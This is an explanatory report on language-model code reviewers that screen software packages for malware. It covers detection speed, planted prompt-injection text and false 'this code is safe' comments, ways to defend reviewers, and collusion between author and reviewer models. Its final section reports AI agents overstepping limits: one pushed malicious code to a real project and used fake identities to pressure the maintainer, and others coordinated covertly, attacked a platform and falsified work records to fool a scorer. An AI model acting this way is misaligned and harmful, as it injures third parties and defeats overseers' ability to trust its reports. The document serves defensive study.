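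The table compares that case with four others. The times for LiteLLM, a library for using language models, and telnyx, a library for a telephone and messaging service, come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The axios times come from Trend Micro and from Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*. For TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, Appwrite repeats Socket's claim about Socket's own scanner, and InfoQ (2026) gives a similar time for the public discovery. Socket's *node-ipc* (2026) lists exact times for the node-ipc attack. All times run from the package's first malicious release.

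| Attack | First known automated alarm | Report to the registry or public | Removal or quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | not published | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx, March | not published | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |
| axios, March | 16 min before the release | by 1 h 17 min | 3 h 4 min |
| TanStack, May | within 6 min | about 20 min | not published |
| node-ipc, May | 3 to 5 min | within 50 min (Datadog's customers) | not published |

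The fastest times all come from companies describing their own products. PyPI's times are the most independent, because the registry doesn't sell a scanner, but they show when someone first reported the malware. A company could have detected it earlier without reporting it.

The node-ipc result is credible because Socket and Datadog both flagged the releases within minutes. But it is a single case, and the malicious code was easier to catch because it was obfuscated, which models readily flag as suspicious. Datadog's time may also have been partly luck, since its system checks for new releases every 10 minutes and an update therefore waits 5 minutes on average before the review begins.

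In the axios attack, an early alarm didn't prevent the damage. Automated scanners flagged the malicious dependency six minutes after it appeared and 16 minutes before the attackers released the version of axios that used it. npm removed the releases more than three hours later. According to the United Nations University, the first infection on a computer monitored by the security company Huntress came 89 seconds after the axios release. Even a reviewer that needs five minutes would have been too late for that computer. Tafani-Dereeper acknowledges that the attack also affected several components that Datadog itself maintains.

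People also had trouble passing on the alarm. StepSecurity, another security company, says that before any person had read the code, its AI reviewer flagged the release and a separate tool detected infected machines contacting the attackers' server. An employee then filed two reports in the axios repository, but the attackers controlled a maintainer's GitHub account and deleted both.

One of the reviewers that caught the axios attack was a three-day-old prototype. In *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, Desimone (2026) describes building it in an afternoon at Elastic, a software company that also sells security tools. The program monitored the 15,000 most downloaded packages, compared each new release with the previous one, and used a model to judge whether the diff was malicious. It ran over a weekend without a false alarm and then flagged axios 0.30.4, the second of the two malicious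 releases. Elastic notified the axios project 50 minutes after that release appeared (Elastic, 2026).

This is evidence that a model can flag an update that merely adds a malicious dependency, a question the controlled tests left open. It doesn't show how often a model would do so. Desimone had told the model to report only high-confidence cases, had developed the prompt on the telnyx attack, and warns that such a small sample could mean overfitting. Elastic's ordinary security software had already raised alerts on a machine that installed the package, and the prototype contributed by identifying where the infection came from.

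Users discovered the LiteLLM attack and sent PyPI 13 reports. One came from Callum McMahon, who noticed the problem and then used Anthropic's model Claude to confirm the malware, according to Willison (2026).

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in about two and a half hours, or nearly 800 a minute. If a reviewer had reported them after 5 minutes instead of 79, and PyPI had taken just as long to respond, about 60,000 downloads, or half, would still have happened, assuming a steady rate. Reducing that number further would have depended on how quickly PyPI acted. For telnyx, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine, but not until almost two hours after the first report.

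TanStack users faced the same problem in May. The attack became public within about 20 minutes, but it hit companies including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software.

PyPI, Desimone and Tafani-Dereeper all recommend a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes a package manager ignore releases younger than a set age, such as three or seven days. A reviewer then has days rather than seconds to find an attack, and people have time to confirm the alarm and remove the release. All five attacks in the table came to light well within three days. But a cooldown also delays urgent fixes. PyPI notes that Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the waiting period for security updates by default, so those updates still need a fast review.

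## Planted instructions and collusion when a reviewer monitors other models

As more companies run language-model reviewers, attackers gain a reason to write text aimed at the reviewer. A language model receives its instructions and the code under review as one sequence of text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can therefore put instructions to the model in the code, which is called prompt injection. An attacker can also write a comment that makes a false claim, such as that a security team has approved the code, and the model may treat the claim as true.

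A rule-based scanner, such as one that uses taint analysis to trace whether a token reaches the network, gives the same result however the comments describe the code. Attackers can still evade it by writing code that its rules don't cover, and they can sometimes suppress its alarms. Many scanners let programmers silence a false alarm by putting a special marker beside the code, and the marker works no matter who wrote it.

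A language-model reviewer usually has both weaknesses, because ordinary code chooses which files the model reads and what happens to its answers. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examines 12 open-source AI tools that search code for security flaws, including two that Evron helps maintain. It identifies 13 ways the fixed steps around the model can cause a tool to miss a real flaw. In one demonstration, six tools discarded the same file before their model saw its code, and five of them gave no sign of this in their reports. In another finding, one tool ran a rule-based scanner with its silencing markers still in force and didn't report what they had hidden.

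A better model would not prevent these losses, because they happen before or after the model runs. Evron did not measure how often they occur in real projects, and the maintainers had fixed many of them by the time the study came out.

### Comments that claim the code is safe

In Plate's 2023 trials, reassuring comments could change GPT-3.5's verdict from malicious to benign. Newer models seem harder to fool. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) gave eight models 100 short pieces of code, each with one security flaw. The models reviewed each piece without comments and again with comments that falsely described it as safe.

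| Model | Flaws found without comments | Flaws found with false comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 94% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 92% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 92% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89% | 93% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96% | 92% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 71% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70% | 72% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53% | 58% | 12 | 17 |

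None of the changes in detection was statistically significant. Across all eight models, the false comments coincided with 48 new misses and 53 new detections, which gives no sign that they reduced detection on average. Thornton also tried more elaborate comments on 30 of the samples, but they were no more effective.

Evron points out that the same study reports 28 individual misses that Thornton attributes to the comments. The five commercial models (the first five in the table) made 14 of these misses with a plain prompt, 10 with a prompt that prescribed a procedure, and 4 with a prompt that warned the model not to trust comments.

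The comments probably did not cause all 28 misses. With the plain prompt, the same five models also found 13 flaws when the comments were present that they had missed without them. Each model judged each version only once, so many of the changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs. One case looks more like a real effect, because three of the five models missed the same authorization flaw once the comments were added.

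Evron tried a planted safety comment on one of the 12 tools, RepoAudit, running on the much newer GPT-6 Astra. The tool dropped a real flaw in one of three runs. Such a comment can therefore still mislead a strong model, but three runs are too few to estimate how often. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Planted text that targets the way the tool reads the model's answer appears to be far more effective than text arguing that the code is safe. Evron cites a study by Sun, Oprea and Wong in which such text turned 55% to 99% of correctly detected flaws into benign verdicts. The two studies used different models and test sets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that builders should worry about the program around the model at least as much as about how easily the model is misled.

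All of these tests concern security flaws, and the results may not carry over to malicious capabilities. Thornton suggests that models resist false comments partly because they can check a claim against the code. For example, if a comment says that a database query is safe, a model can read the query to check. But if the code sends a token to `statusUrl` and a comment says that the address belongs to the company's release server, nothing in the code can confirm or refute this. False claims could therefore plausibly do more damage to a reviewer that judges intent.

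### Planted text in public code

At least one attacker has put text meant for AI scanners in malicious code. Koi Security, a company that monitors software packages, found an npm package called eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 that imitated a popular tool for checking JavaScript. Its install script sent all of the computer's environment variables to an outside address. The code also contained a sentence that the program never used, written to tell any AI reading it that the code was legitimate.

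Koi does not know whether the planted sentence fooled any tool, but Koi's own scanner flagged the package because of it. Honest developers rarely have a reason to assure a reviewer that their package is safe, so planted text can be a useful warning sign.

The attacker hardly needed the trick, because npm left the package up even after OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024) listed it as malicious in February 2024. The attacker kept publishing new versions, and when The Hacker News (2025) reported the case in December 2025, the package was still available and had almost 19,000 downloads.

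Planted text also appears in the discussions around code. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the website hides from people but AI agents receive. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, most of it harmless notes and leftovers. Language models classified the items in two rounds, and the remaining items were checked against the projects' own templates and reviewed by hand. This left 2,281 items with text meant for AI agents, or 16 per million items searched.

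| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating or instructing a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an AI writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting or identifying contributors' agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

Attacks are very rare, at about one in 3.3 million items. Only two of the 43 attacks specifically targeted code-review agents, though 19 addressed any agent that read them. The rate of AI-directed hidden text more than doubled between June and September 2026, but the increase came mostly from text that projects wrote for their own agents, and attacks showed no clear trend.

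The count is a lower bound because it leaves out visible text and anything inside the code itself, which is where the npm package carried its message and Thornton put the false comments. It therefore gives little indication of how often package reviewers encounter planted text.

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks on five current models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out all or part of the instructions in eight cases (19%), and the other four models never did. Neither of the two attacks on code-review agents worked on any model. These were single responses under approximate conditions, so real agents may do better or worse, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using the cheapest model as a first filter.

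A model can resist an attack by refusing to answer, but this also stops the review. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 16. A few of these refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text. If the surrounding program treats a missing answer as "nothing found", the attacker succeeds even though the model never obeyed. Evron found a similar mistake in three of the 12 tools. When these tools could not interpret an answer, they counted it as "no vulnerability". Evron recommends recording such cases as "not analyzed".

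### Defenses

The basic defense is to treat everything in the repository as data rather than instructions. OpenAI's Codex Security, one of the tools Evron examined, tells its model to do this in every prompt and lets it dismiss a finding only on evidence from the code, so a comment claiming safety doesn't count. Another tool, raptor, marks off untrusted text and reopens findings that the model was persuaded to dismiss. The drop from 14 misses to 4 in Thornton's test suggests that even a simple warning helps, although the numbers are small. But the warning is only more text for the model to read, so it can't guarantee that the model will ignore a later instruction.

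Removing the planted text is more reliable when possible. In the replay experiment, no model carried out an attack once the researchers removed the hidden comments. Removing hidden comments also deletes notes that projects rely on, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only what outsiders wrote.

Code comments are a harder case because they can help a reviewer understand the code. Thornton advises against removing them, mainly because DeepSeek Chat found 93% of the flaws with the false comments in place and 89% after their removal. But Thornton's own test found that this difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence against removing comments, a defense used by Plate and by Wyss and colleagues.

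Searching GitHub for planted instructions produces many false alarms, because so many people there discuss prompt injection. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 typical phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false positives. A language model did no better, since only 32 (3%) of the 1,019 items that it labeled as attacks and that passed the template check were real.

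Fixed rules are useful alongside the model because comments in the code don't affect them. For example, a rule can check whether `statusUrl` points to one of the company's own domains, using a list like the one Datadog uses with BewAIre. Thornton gave the models a rule-based scanner's findings and had them check each one. Detection rose to 96.9%, and the models found 27 of the 57 flaws they had missed with the false comments.

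That probably overstates the benefit. Thornton had confirmed beforehand that scanners could detect every flaw in the test, so the hints pointed to the right answer far more often than they would in practice. The study also didn't measure false alarms, and a model that agreed with every hint would have scored well.

The rules protect against planted text only if the model can't overrule them. Evron therefore recommends letting either the rules or the model raise a finding alone, and using agreement between them only to rank findings. This is the "either" rule again, and it lowers precision. Builders should also make the scanner ignore markers that silence findings, or at least report every finding a marker hid.

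Operators can test their own reviewers for these weaknesses with Evron's method, which is to change the code without changing what it does, such as by adding comments, and check that the reviewer still reports the same finding. This requires only the original and changed versions, not a labeled collection. A reviewer that passes may still fail against someone who keeps adjusting the text to suit a particular model. Thornton used fixed comments, so didn't test this either.

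The last defense is to limit the damage a wrong verdict can do. Nakibly and Babo advise projects to keep passwords and unnecessary permissions away from agents that read outsiders' text, and never to let a change pass a security gate on a model's verdict alone. A person who makes the final decision has to see the same text as the model. GitHub hides some of the text from one of them, so they may otherwise be judging different documents.

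### When a model wrote the code

So far the attacker has been a person. Language models now write a large share of new code, and companies use other models, or more copies of the same one, to review it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that safety increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents.

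A reviewing model could let through another model's harmful change for three quite different reasons:

- Collusion means that the reviewer lets through what it should flag, in coordination with the author. The two might exchange messages or follow a shared understanding.
- A shared blind spot means that neither model recognizes the problem. There is no coordination, and the reviewer would make the same mistake if a person had written the code.
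- Self-leniency means that the reviewer judges code more kindly because the same model wrote it.

In each case the reviewer approves a bad change, so the approval alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The reviewer's written reasons may not be enough either. In the SocketAI test, for example, GPT-4 correctly described one attack but scored it just too low to flag. The score was badly calibrated, but someone looking for collusion could find it suspicious.

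Shared blind spots are the easiest to measure, at least between two reviewers. GPT-3.5 missed 52 of the 2,180 malicious packages in the SocketAI test, and GPT-4 missed 90. If their misses had been unrelated, the expected number that both missed would be

$$2{,}180 \times \frac{52}{2{,}180} \times \frac{90}{2{,}180} \approx 2$$

They both missed about 20, roughly ten times as many. Some of the overlap may come from near-copies, since one hard file can appear in several packages.

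Thornton's results show a similar pattern. At least three of the five commercial models missed the same three flaws in uncommented code: one that depended on the timing of two operations, one that leaked information through how long a check took, and a mistake in Java access rules. If the misses were unrelated, the models' overall miss rates would predict about 0.3 such flaws in a set of 100. Scoring may explain some of the overlap, because Thornton counted a flaw as found only if the answer contained a keyword from a list for that flaw, and a poor list would count against every model.

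These figures compare two reviewers, not an author and a reviewer. Shared blind spots probably matter most for accidental flaws, because a model that doesn't recognize a flaw may well write it and later approve it, whereas a model that deliberately adds code to steal a token can recognize what that code does.

Testing whether a model is lenient toward its own code requires a different experiment. Several models would each write code and review all of the code, and the researchers would check whether a model approves its own faulty code more often than the other models approve that same code. A model could also do this without being lenient, if it misses the same flaws when reviewing as when writing. Showing the reviewer identical code under different authors' names would help distinguish leniency from this blind spot, though a model might still recognize its own style.

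The two SocketAI tests offer only indirect evidence about how models review their own code, because the models reread their own reports instead. They repeated mistakes in one test and withdrew correct findings in the other, so a model reviewing its own work can evidently be too harsh as well as too lenient.

Collusion is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence of coordination as well as a wrong verdict. A hidden message between two agents would not be enough. Nakibly and Babo found 1,084 hidden notes that a project's agents used to coordinate, for example to avoid working on the same issue twice. The projects had set this up themselves. Another 47 hidden notes recorded approvals or skipped checks. Anyone who can comment could post a similar note, so an agent that accepts one without checking its author could approve a bad change without colluding.

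### Two incidents from July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 involved models that tried to deceive a reviewer or cooperated without permission, but neither shows a code reviewer colluding with an author.

AISI was testing how well models could break into simulated company networks, with internet access and some of their safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, most of them in a single line of activity.

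In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted a pull request with malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It then created false identities to press the maintainer for approval. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that one of them claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A member of the public warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

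One agent controlled both the author's account and the supposed reviewer's, so this was not collusion. The real reviewer was a person, whom the agent failed to deceive. The case is still a warning for any reviewer, human or model, that treats other people's approval as evidence about intent.

The same agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them, so human attackers are no longer the only ones who attempt prompt injection. AISI cautions that it doesn't know how far the agent understood that its targets were real, and that the conditions differed from those in which the public uses these models.

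The second incident involved OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test. Two staff members from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, went to OpenAI to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

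These agents were taking a test and cooperated to fool its automated scorer. They wrongly believed it would read the records of their work to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The exact figures are uncertain because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read this material.

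For code review, the incident undermines the assumptions that an author model and a reviewer can't communicate unless someone gives them a way to, and that the reviewer can trust the author's record of its own work. The code itself and logs that the author can't change are better evidence.
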